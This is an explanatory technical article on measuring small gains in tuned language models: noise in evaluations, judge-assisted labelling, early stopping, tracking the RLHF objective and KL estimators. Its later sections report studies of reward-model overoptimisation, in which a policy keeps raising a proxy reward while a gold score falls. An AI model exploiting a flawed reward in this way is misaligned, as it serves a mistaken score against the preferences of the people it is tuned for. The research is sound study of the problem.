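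The two models do not need the same number of responses. If the baseline is a frozen reference model, the developer can sample many responses from it once and reuse them in every later test. The baseline's response noise then almost disappears, and the error with eight fresh responses per prompt from the tuned model falls from 0.026 to 0.021.

The evaluator must still average the responses to each prompt before calculating the standard error, because the N × K responses are not independent.

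Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove response noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of a single answer's score is 1/4, of which 1/6 is response noise. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question always right or always wrong. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it is now prompt noise, which resampling can't reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, and it tests the model under conditions its users may never see.

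When an answer is a single token (a word or part of one), Miller recommends scoring the model by the probability it gives to the right answer. In the example, this removes all the response noise, which makes up two thirds of the variance. The same approach should work for a judge model that states its verdict in one token, but not for one that reasons at length first.

### Adding cheap scores to a few human labels

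A judge or reward model can score thousands of responses for the price of a few human judgements, but its errors may favour one of the models. Prediction-powered inference uses the cheap scores to reduce the variance of a human evaluation without taking on their bias. Suppose people have compared two models on L prompts, and a scorer has compared them on the same L prompts and on U others. Let d be the human result on a prompt, either a difference in ratings or a verdict, and f the scorer's result. The estimated gain is

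(average d on the L prompts) + λ × (average f on the U prompts − average f on the L prompts).

The second part corrects for luck in the choice of prompts. If the scorer rates the tuned model unusually well on the L prompts, people probably did too, and the correction lowers the estimate. A constant scorer bias towards the tuned model raises both averages of f equally, so it cancels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, however biased the scorer is. At λ = 0, the estimate uses the human results alone.

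The best λ is Cov(d, f) / [(1 + L/U) Var(f)], which gives a variance of

(Var(d)/L) × [1 − ρ²U/(L + U)],

where ρ is now the correlation between d and f across prompts. With plenty of unlabelled prompts, the method saves a share ρ² of the human labels.

If the win rate is near 50% and the scorer agrees with the same share a of human verdicts whichever model they favour, ρ is 2a − 1.

| Agreement with human verdicts (a) | Labels saved | Labels needed to detect a 52% win rate |
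|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 0% | 4,900 |
| 0.6 | 4% | 4,700 |
| 0.7 | 16% | 4,100 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 64% | 1,800 |

The best combination of judges in the Chatbot Arena data agreed with 68.6% of votes, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 14%. That saving is modest, but in the earlier example with 500 human labels, prediction-powered inference lowers the standard error from 2.2 points to 2.05, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction raised it to 5.1. Prediction-powered inference also works when people disagree, because it estimates the average human verdict without classifying any verdicts as mistakes.

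Gao and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of human-rated translations, each with 25 to 35 automatic metrics. On four of the datasets, the best metrics saved 9%, 14%, 16% and 19% of the labels. BLEU, an older metric based on overlapping words, saved at most 1.4%.

How well a metric ranked whole systems poorly predicted how much it saved. On Chinese-to-English translation, the metric whose average scores correlated best with human averages, at 0.98, saved 6%, while another with a correlation of 0.94 saved 9%. Savings depend on how closely the metric matches human judgments of the difference between two systems' outputs for the same text. Frick and colleagues' training results showed the same pattern.

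The human labels are still necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the judge model GEMBA, the nominal 95% intervals were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding human labels raised coverage to about 95%.

The method is less reliable with few labels, because the evaluator must estimate λ and the variance from the same small sample. In simulations with 20 labels, a test at the 5% level had a false positive rate of up to 12.3%, and 10.4% even with normally distributed data. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences to show what chance alone would produce. Excess false positives are more of a concern for pilots and small categories of prompts than for a test with thousands of labels. The labelled prompts must also be a random sample from the same population as the rest. If people label only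 the prompts on which the judge's scores seem uncertain, the bias no longer cancels.

### A limit on what a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit holds however many verdicts the judge supplies.

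A test with two possible answers per question shows why. The judge marks the model's answer correct when it matches the judge's own. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, the model is at least as likely as the judge to be right when they disagree. A judge that marks all the model's errors wrong must therefore also mark at least as many correct answers wrong. If the judge also does no worse than chance, the highest possible ρ² for a model with error rate e is (1 − 2e)/(2 − 2e). This is 47% for a model that is wrong 5% of the time and 38% for one that is wrong 20% of the time, and it never exceeds 50%.

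In experiments on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half the human labels, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A team tuning one of the strongest available models therefore can't expect a judge to replace most of its human labels.

The two-answer argument applies only when the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model is. It is of little use for a win rate near 50%, because any useful judge agrees with people more often than the tuned model wins. There, the share of labels saved is limited to (2a − 1)², where a is the judge's rate of agreement with human verdicts, so saving half the labels takes a rate of about 85%. If individual people agree with each other less often than that, even an excellent judge may not reach that rate.

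### Stopping as soon as the result is significant

Checking the results as judgements arrive and stopping once p falls below 0.05 raises the false positive rate above 5%. Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator checks after every 100 judgements, up to 1,000. Each check alone has a 5% chance of a false positive, and she stops at the first one. Her overall chance of a false positive is therefore higher than 5%, but it is less than the 50% she would get by adding up the ten checks, because each check includes all the earlier judgements.

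| Equally spaced checks | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of judgements, the chance of a false positive approaches 100%, because the z-score keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold. Testing several models also raises the chance of a false positive. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, testing all six pairs at the 5% level gave at least one false positive 19% of the time. In the real comparison of six models, correcting for the number of tests reduced the number of significant differences from five to three.

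An evaluator who wants to stop early can use a stricter threshold. If she plans five equally spaced checks, the O'Brien-Fleming design from clinical trials requires a z-score of 4.56 at the first check, falling to 2.04 at the last. It needs at most 3% more judgements than a test with a single check, for a total of about 5,040 at a 52% win rate. The Pocock design requires 2.41 at every check. It stops sooner when the gain is large, but it may need 23% more judgements than the single-check test, for a total of about 6,020.

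Both designs fix the number of checks in advance. Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator check after every judgement and stop at any time. The version Kotawala uses keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. If the models are equal, its expected value at any later point is at most 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore declare a difference when it reaches 20 and keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%.

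Kotawala found that this freedom multiplied the required sample on MMLU-Pro by 2.15, coincidentally the same as the median factor by which pairing reduced it. At that rate, detecting a 52% win rate would take about 10,500 judgements. Some tests still finish early. A fixed test would need 2,362 questions to detect a 2.4-point gap, while in simulations of that gap the anytime-valid test stopped after about 1,000 to 5,000.

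A valid stopping rule controls false positives, but a test that stops early still exaggerates a small gain, as any weak test does. If the true win rate is 52% and a Pocock test stops after its first 1,200 judgements, the measured win rate will be at least 53.5%. A developer who needs to know the size of the gain, for example to weigh it against extra computing costs, should keep collecting judgements after the test becomes significant.

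## Following the training objective directly

The tests described so far all need responses and judgements that a training run doesn't supply. But every step of reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy and scores them with the reward model. These scores measure the training objective J and can't show whether people prefer the tuned model. Over a few hundred steps, though, they can provide enough data to show changes in J much smaller than a separate test of ordinary size would detect.

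### What a training run records

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents the TRL library's implementation of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that early RLHF systems used. At each step, the software logs the mean reward-model score (objective/scores), an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model (objective/kl), and the score minus β times that divergence (objective/rlhf_reward). The last of these is an estimate of J. The documentation calls it "the ultimate objective of the RLHF training" and says it should keep going up if training works as intended.

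A separate entry, policy/approxkl_avg, also measures KL divergence, but between consecutive versions of the policy, so it shows the size of the latest update, not the distance from the reference model. The logged score can also include more than the reward model's output, because developers can subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any response that doesn't finish within the length limit. With a penalty of 1.0, cutting the share of unfinished responses from 10% to 5% raises the mean score by 0.05 even if the writing is no better.

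Hugging Face's benchmark run tunes a small model to summarise Reddit posts, with each processor handling 64 responses per step. With eight processors, the run would score 512 responses per step and take about 1,950 steps to cover its million responses.

### J and the distance to the optimum

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises J is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. DPO starts from the same solution. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

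r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z.

J is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. Substituting for r, the reference model cancels:

J = β log Z + β E[log(π*/π_ref) − log(π/π_ref)] = β log Z − β E[log(π/π*)] = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, prove the same identity for individual tokens.

Z depends on the prompt, the reward model, the reference model and β, none of which change during an ordinary run. On a fixed set of prompts, J therefore rises exactly when the policy's average divergence from its optimum falls. At β = 0.05, a rise of 0.1 in J means that this divergence has fallen by 2 nats. In practice log Z is unknown, so J shows how much the divergence has changed but not how much remains. Values of J are also not comparable between runs that use different reward models or different values of β.

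Neither the score nor the KL divergence alone can show this. Suppose the reference model's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training shifts probability towards high-scoring responses as efficiently as possible. Raising the mean score to a then costs a²/2 nats. With β = 0.5, the optimum is at a mean score of 2:

| Mean score | KL from the reference model | KL from the optimum | J |
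|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The score and the divergence from the reference model both keep rising, but J falls once the policy passes the optimum. With TRL's default β of 0.05, the optimum in this example would be 20 standard deviations above the starting score, so a real run would stop long before reaching it.

### Estimating the KL divergence

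Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so training software estimates it from sampled responses. The simplest estimator, K1, averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over those samples. It is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, although the true KL divergence is never negative.

A common alternative, K3, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero over the policy's responses, so the expected value doesn't change, and the sum is never negative. If the log-ratios are normally distributed and the true divergence is κ nats, K1 has a variance of 2κ per response and K3 has a variance of e^(2κ) − 1 − 2κ. K3 is therefore less noisy than K1 when the divergence is below about 0.6 nats. At 0.01 nats, its standard deviation is a tenth of K1's. Above 0.6 nats, K3 quickly becomes much noisier than K1, because a few responses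 that are far more likely under the reference model than under the policy produce very large ratios.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured these errors on a GPT-2 model they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, K1 averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, which implies a spread of about 3.6 nats between single responses. K3 averaged 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute K3's low average to numerical instability. Sampling could also explain it, since even 4,000 responses may not include the rare ones with the largest ratios.

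Their own estimator gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11. At each position in a response, it replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over all possible next tokens. This technique, called Rao-Blackwellisation, removes the noise from sampling each token at its own position, but the preceding tokens are still random. The models already compute these distributions, so the technique needs no extra runs, and the estimate is never negative. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 has about the same effect as doubling the number of responses.

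By contrast, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes K3 as the lower-variance choice. Amini and colleagues apply K3 to the ratio for a whole response, while Shah and colleagues add up K3 terms for single tokens, where the ratios stay closer to one.

For tracking J, a better KL estimator helps less than these figures suggest. At β = 0.05, a spread of 3.6 nats contributes only 0.008 to the standard error of a 512-response step, while scores with a standard deviation of 1 contribute 0.044. A less noisy KL estimate can even make J noisier, because the noise in K1 can offset the noise in the score. At the optimum the two cancel exactly, since r − β log(π/π_ref) equals β log Z for every response to a prompt.

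The choice of estimator matters more for training. Amini and colleagues repeated a training run five times with each estimator, and both score and divergence varied much more between runs with K1. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, varying β. Training with the new estimator produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between score and divergence.

An estimator can also measure J correctly while the optimiser improves something else. Training is meant to follow the gradient of J, the direction of change that raises J fastest, but Shah and colleagues show that an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence can produce a biased gradient. If a developer adds K1 directly to the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty appears in the log but has no systematic effect on the policy. K1 gives an unbiased gradient if the developer instead subtracts it from the reward, as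 PPO implementations of RLHF do. K3 gives a biased gradient either way.

In their experiments on maths problems, adding K1 to the loss made training unstable at some values of β, and adding K3 to the reward made it collapse. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, where the GRPO algorithm puts it, despite K3's bias. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that another estimator, K2 (half the squared log-ratio), gives the correct gradient when added to the loss, but that its average is generally not the KL divergence, so it's unsuitable for logging.

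### How precisely training measures J

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each step scores 512 responses. Over 200 steps, the run scores 102,400 responses, and their mean has a standard error of 1/√102,400, or about 0.003. The difference between the means of two 200-step windows has a standard error of 0.0044. If a developer instead tests each of two models on 500 separate responses, the difference has a standard error of √(2/500), or 0.063. The 20-Elo gain raises the mean score by 0.1, which is 1.6 standard errors in the separate tests and about 23 in the training log.

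Nearly all of this advantage comes from the number of responses, which training has to generate and score anyway. A separate test with as many responses could match it, but few developers would pay for one.

Following J also avoids the shrinkage that a second scorer causes. Because the reward model defines J, its scores have no error relative to J. With a judge model that disagreed with the reward model at random on 30% of pairs, detecting the same improvement would take about six times as many comparisons.

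### What the small standard error leaves out

The figure of 0.003 comes from treating 200 steps as repeated measurements of one model, but the policy changes at every step. If J rises steadily, the mean over the window matches J at the midpoint, and the final policy's J is higher by half the total rise. If a developer fits a straight line instead, the standard error is about 0.006 for the final policy's J and about 0.011 for the rise across the window. Both are still small, but they are correct only if J rose in a straight line. Wang's averages over five consecutive checkpoints also combine different policies, but over a shorter stretch of training.

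Different steps also use different prompts, so the arbitrary constants in a reward model's scores don't cancel between windows, and a batch of prompts that happen to score high looks like progress. Comparing complete passes through the training prompts solves this, but by the second pass the policy has already trained on those prompts and may do better on them than on new ones. The difference can be small. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found nearly identical rewards on training and test prompts after up to six passes. Periodically scoring some responses to held-out prompts would reveal any difference and takes little compute.

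Steps are also correlated, because each policy starts from the previous policy's parameters. If an update raises J by chance, the gain can persist for many steps. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring steps and decays geometrically with distance, the standard error of the 200-step mean rises from 0.003 to about 0.014. This matters if the developer wants to know whether a recipe produces a steady trend, because a drift in one run may not recur in the next.

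### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers often keep the checkpoint with the highest measured score, which tends to overestimate that checkpoint's true mean score. The mean score from a single 512-response step has a standard error of 0.044. If the policy isn't improving at all, the highest of 200 such scores will be about 0.12 above the true mean on average, which is more than the gain of 0.1 in the example.

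Testing each checkpoint separately reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The best of 20 equally good checkpoints, each scored on 500 fresh responses, will look about 0.08 better than it is. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint removes shared prompt noise but not response noise.

Choosing the highest scorer is reasonable when checkpoints really differ. If their true scores vary as much as the measurement errors do, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is real. To find out how good the winner is, the developer needs to score it again on new responses, preferably to new prompts. Rescoring is especially important when comparing recipes with different numbers of saved checkpoints, because a recipe with 20 checkpoints has more chances of a lucky score than a recipe with one.

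### Reweighting old responses

A developer can sometimes measure a small change in J without sampling from the new policy. Suppose she has scored responses from an old version, π₀, and wants to know how much better a slightly later version, π₁, would do. If π₁ is 10% more likely than π₀ to give a particular response, she counts that response 1.1 times. In general, each response gets the weight w = π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x). A weighted average over the old responses has the same expected value as an ordinary average over new ones, because multiplying π₀ by π₁/π₀ gives π₁. Amini and colleagues use this method to estimate a KL divergence from slightly outdated samples, and it also works for J.

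Let h = r − β log(π₀/π_ref), the contribution of one response to the old policy's J. Under the new policy, the same response contributes h − β log w. The change in J is therefore

ΔJ = E₀[w(h − β log w)] − E₀[h] = E₀[(w − 1)h] − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π₀),

where E₀ is an average over the old policy's responses. Because the weights average one, she can subtract a constant from h for each prompt, such as an earlier estimate of its mean, without changing the expected result. This removes the arbitrary constants in the reward model's scores.

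If the two policies are identical, every weight w is one and the estimate is exactly zero, with no noise. For a small update, w − 1 is close to log w, which is proportional to the size of the update. Halving the update halves both the expected gain and the noise, so the number of responses needed stays about the same. With two independent sets of responses, halving the update quadruples the number needed.

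The advantage disappears as the two policies diverge. If the log-weights are normally distributed and the KL divergence between the policies is κ, the weights have a variance of e^(2κ) − 1. If the weights are also unrelated to the scores, and σ² is the variance of h, the estimate from n responses has a variance of about (e^(2κ) − 1)σ²/n, compared with 2σ²/n for two independent sets of n responses.

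| KL between the two versions (nats) | Standard deviation of the weights | Responses needed, compared with independent sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.005× |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05× |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.9× |
| 2 | 7.3 | 27× |
| 5 | 148 | 11,000× |

Reweighting stops being worthwhile at about 0.55 nats. Long responses reach that point after a much smaller update because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. If an update changes the policy by 0.001 nats per token, the old and new policies are 0.05 nats apart on a 50-token summary but 5 nats apart on a 5,000-token chain of reasoning. Shah and colleagues mention this variance as a practical obstacle with long sequences. Training algorithms avoid this problem by using a separate ratio for each token or, in PPO, by removing the incentive to push a ratio beyond a limit. These methods help keep training stable, but their estimates of J are biased.

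The failure can be hard to notice. At 5 nats, half of the total weight falls on about one in 1,300 of the old responses. A sample of a thousand may include none of these, and the calculated standard error will then be far too small. An average weight well below one is a warning sign.

The estimate is also too high if the developer reuses the responses that produced the update. Training raised the probability of responses in that batch that scored well by chance, so reweighting the same batch counts their lucky scores as improvement. The developer can avoid this bias by using responses that the old policy generated but that training didn't use.

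### What DPO shows without sampling

DPO generates no responses during training, so it leaves no record of J. Developers can instead track the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), on held-out preference pairs. The implicit margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and the pair's loss is −log σ(margin). Before training, every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

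Held-out loss shows whether the policy has learned preferences that carry over to new pairs. The texts are fixed, so the loss has no response noise, and evaluating two checkpoints on the same pairs gives a paired comparison. A developer can therefore detect a small change in held-out loss with relatively few pairs.

The average margin is less reliable because it can rise when the policy becomes more extreme without ranking more pairs correctly. Suppose a policy gives the preferred response a margin of 2 on 80% of pairs and −2 on the rest. If further training doubles every margin, the average margin rises from 1.2 to 2.4, while the share of pairs ranked correctly stays at 80%. The held-out loss rises from 0.53 to 0.82 because it heavily penalises confident mistakes.

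None of these measures shows what the policy would generate. Suppose training halves the probability of a preferred response and cuts the probability of the rejected one to a tenth of what it was. The margin rises by β log 5 and the loss falls, but the policy now generates the preferred response half as often. The lost probability has gone to other responses that the held-out pairs don't cover, and these may be better or worse than either.

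Scoring the policy's own responses with the implicit reward can't measure J. The average implicit reward over those responses is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the penalty in J, so subtracting the penalty always gives zero. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so measuring J takes fresh responses and a separate reward model.

### Held-out curves in practice

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used held-out reward as the main measure in a study that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models mostly on maths problems with checkable answers and held out 1,000 random prompts from the same dataset. Every 100 training steps, the model answered each held-out prompt 16 times. At their standard batch size, each evaluation required about a fifth as many responses as 100 steps of training. Their recipe, ScaleRL,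 has no KL penalty, so J is the share of correct answers.

They fitted an S-shaped curve to this share as a function of computing time. One of its parameters is the asymptote, the level at which the curve would flatten out. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely predicted results up to 16,000, and a fit to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted the rest. Fitting a curve to many checkpoints also avoids the exaggeration that comes from choosing the best-scoring one.

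Three runs of ScaleRL gave an error margin of ±0.02 in the asymptote for judging whether a difference between recipes is real. With 16,000 responses per check, response noise has a standard error of at most 0.004, and prompt noise is shared because every run used the same held-out prompts. Variation between runs was therefore probably the main source of error. In an earlier recipe, a change in numerical precision raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, which is well outside the margin. But many of the variants tested against the final recipe reached similar asymptotes, and these were compared mainly by how efficiently they used compute.

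A margin based on three runs is uncertain, and it comes from a recipe that Khatri and colleagues chose partly for its stability, so less stable recipes may vary more. The order of two curves can also change during training. Small batches looked better early and worse later, so a precisely measured lead at step 500 may not last.

Khatri and colleagues argue that held-out prompts from the training distribution suit this kind of prediction better than separate benchmarks. Their evidence supports this for checkable answers, where a higher score means more correct answers. A reward model's score has no natural ceiling and becomes less trustworthy as training pushes it up, so the S-shaped curve and the ±0.02 margin may not apply to preference tuning. Even on maths, runs with small batches kept improving on held-out prompts after their benchmark results had stalled.

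Brown and colleagues tracked J itself while comparing PPO with their own preference-tuning algorithm, KLQ. They tuned 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue, using 75,000 responses per run in batches of 192, or about 390 steps. The two algorithms had similar curves for J on both training and held-out prompts, and ended at similar values. When they varied β, the final scores did not change smoothly with the divergence, which they attribute to noise in training. The curves show no large difference between the algorithms, but there could still be a small one, because Brown and colleagues had too little computing power for many repeats.

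A judge model, GPT-4o mini, which saw each pair of responses in both orders, nevertheless preferred KLQ's at every value of β on both tasks. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each comparison used only 32 prompts, and detecting even a 60% win rate takes 196. The published intervals are also 80% intervals, not the usual 95%. The comparisons used the same prompts for every value of β, so the results aren't independent. KLQ's responses may really be better in a way the reward model missed, or the set of prompts may just be unusual.

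### When J stays flat

A flat curve can mean that the policy has reached its optimum or that the recipe is bad, but Razin and colleagues show that it can also come from a reward model that gives similar scores to all the responses a policy is likely to produce. They call the variance of these scores among responses to the same prompt the reward variance. They prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. An eightfold drop in V doubles this minimum time. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and it holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses.

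They tested this by tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for true preference. One reward was a compressed version of ArmoRM that ranked every pair of responses in the same order but with smaller score differences, so it was perfectly accurate. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 on the same scale for the ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. Training with the compressed reward still raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models.

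After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and at 0.83 with the increase in true reward. The first correlation is partly automatic, because compressing the scores shrinks both their variance and any gain in them. The correlation with true reward avoids this problem because every run used the same measure of true reward, but it comes from only a handful of reward models.

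Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that worked well for one language model can produce a flat curve for another. A developer can check for this before training by sampling several responses per prompt from the reference model and measuring how much their scores differ.

The identity for J provides another check during training. At the optimum, r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt. Close to the optimum, J can still rise by roughly the variance of this quantity among responses to the same prompt, divided by 2β. This is because the log-ratio between the policy and its optimum is this quantity divided by −β, plus a constant, and a small KL divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio. With β = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 means J can still rise by about 0.1. If J is flat but the quantity still varies widely,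 the policy is not at its optimum, and the developer should look for a problem in the optimiser or its settings.

At the start of training, the quantity is simply the score, so if it varied little even then, the reward model barely separates this policy's responses. Multiplying all the scores by ten would increase the reward variance, but with β unchanged it would have the same effect on the optimum as cutting β to a tenth. The policy would move further from the reference model because of the same small differences.

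## When the objective rises and people do not prefer the result

The main objection to following J is that people may not prefer the new model even when J has risen by 20 standard errors in the training log. The reward model defines J, and an optimiser can raise J just as well when the reward model has learned the wrong thing. Scoring more responses makes the estimate of J more precise but brings J no closer to people's preferences, just as collecting more comparisons doesn't remove a scorer's fixed bias.

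The objection matters less if J and people's preferences diverge only after long training. In that case, a small rise in J early in training is reasonable evidence that people would slightly prefer the new model.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Finding where the objective and human preference diverge requires precise measurements of preference at many stages of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that this would take many human labels, especially when effects are small. In place of people, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter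 policy against each proxy and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both ways, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score R well:

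R(d) = d(α − β_RL · log d), where d = √KL.

KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and R is zero at the start. The constants α and β_RL come from fitting the curve. β_RL is unrelated to the KL coefficient β in J, which was zero in most of these runs. Larger proxies had a smaller β_RL and about the same α.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β_RL − β_RL · log d, is zero. That gives

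log d* = α/β_RL − 1, or KL* = e^(2(α/β_RL − 1)),

and a gold score of β_RL · d* at the peak. A smaller β_RL therefore puts the peak further out. The gold score is back at its starting value when log d = α/β_RL, which is at e² or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) puts the peak at around 10 nats. On this curve, such a policy would be no better than the starting model at 74 nats.

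Both constants drop out if we measure distance relative to the peak. With u = d/d*, the gold score as a share of its maximum is u(1 − log u). The table assumes that the proxy score grows in proportion to d, as it roughly did in the experiments.

| KL, relative to the peak | Proxy score, relative to the peak | Gold score, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 85% |
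| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 92% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 61% |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 0% |

The first half of the proxy's rise to the peak brings 85% of the gold score's gain, and the second half brings the other 15%. The same rise in J can therefore increase the gold score a lot early in training, increase it only a little later on, and lower it past the peak.

### Why the two scores usually rise together at first

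The fitted curve is poor evidence about very small gains. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say the curve probably doesn't hold there. They tried forms with a finite slope, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

A better argument uses the correlation between the proxy and gold scores. Let p be a response's proxy score, and suppose a short stretch of training multiplies each response's probability by e^(λp), for some small λ, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This raises the average proxy score as much as possible for a given KL divergence. The average of any other quantity g then changes by about λ · Cov(g, p), where the covariance is taken over the reference model's responses to the same prompt. The average proxy score rises by λ · Var(p). If g is the gold score, its gain in standard deviations is therefore ρ times the proxy's, where ρ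 is the correlation between the two scores.

The gold score rises at first if the proxy has any positive correlation with it among responses to the same prompt. If that correlation is ρ = 0.5, raising the proxy score by 0.1 standard deviations raises the gold score by 0.05 standard deviations, which is a win rate of about 51.4%.

The argument applies near the reference model, but a small gain can also occur far from it, such as between checkpoints at 12 and 15 nats. There, the relevant correlation is among the current policy's responses, and training has already shifted probability towards whatever the proxy overrates. If the gold score peaks at 10 nats, the curve predicts that going from 12 to 15 raises the proxy score by 12% and lowers the gold score by about 2% of its maximum gain. If that maximum gain is one standard deviation, detecting the loss would take more than 60,000 comparisons.

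Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, the gold score rises by half a unit for each unit of proxy gain and never falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the second cause, that the policy starts to produce responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, but the policy now writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

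Their runs with a KL penalty are a warning against ranking recipes by J. At the same KL divergence, runs with the penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without it, but their gold scores were no better. A higher score at the same divergence means a higher J for any value of β. (The researchers suspect that this result is sensitive to the training settings.)

A gold reward model's scores can also differ from people's preferences. For the test riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold model scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and an answer about potholes at 0.55. Experiments of this kind measure how a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, so they don't measure how well those labels match what people want.

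### Collecting new labels between rounds

Developers often respond to overoptimisation by collecting new preferences on the tuned policy's responses, retraining the reward model and tuning again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this, again using a gold reward model, this time one with 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions, and they ran most settings with eight random seeds.

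In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting value once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so the penalty at 200 nats was only 0.02 score units, and J was almost equal to the proxy score. By the fourth round, with the policy restarted from the original model each round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

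Restarting the policy each round mattered, because when each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. In such a run, J may climb because the optimiser is improving a policy that an earlier round had already damaged. J also can't be compared across rounds, because each has a new reward model.

These models are very small by current standards, and the gold score starts to fall at different points in different setups. OpenAI's figure of 10 nats and the 200 nats here are too far apart to give a developer a safe limit.

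### A held-out score from the same reward model

Amazon's post-training recipe, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026), is a recent case from a full-sized model. The team trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, with RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit. The reward came from an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, with a penalty for long responses. The team started with a public dataset of 112,052 examples and removed those with empty or otherwise unusable responses, which left 75,815 prompts.

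During this stage they plotted the training reward next to a held-out score, measured every five steps on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests. The held-out score used new prompts but the same reward model, so it could reveal overfitting to the training prompts but not a fault in the reward model.

For an outside test, a separate judge model compared the responses with those of an older GPT-4 model, before and after the stage.

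| Arena-Hard v2 prompts | Win rate before RLHF | Win rate after RLHF | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | 88 |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | 102 |

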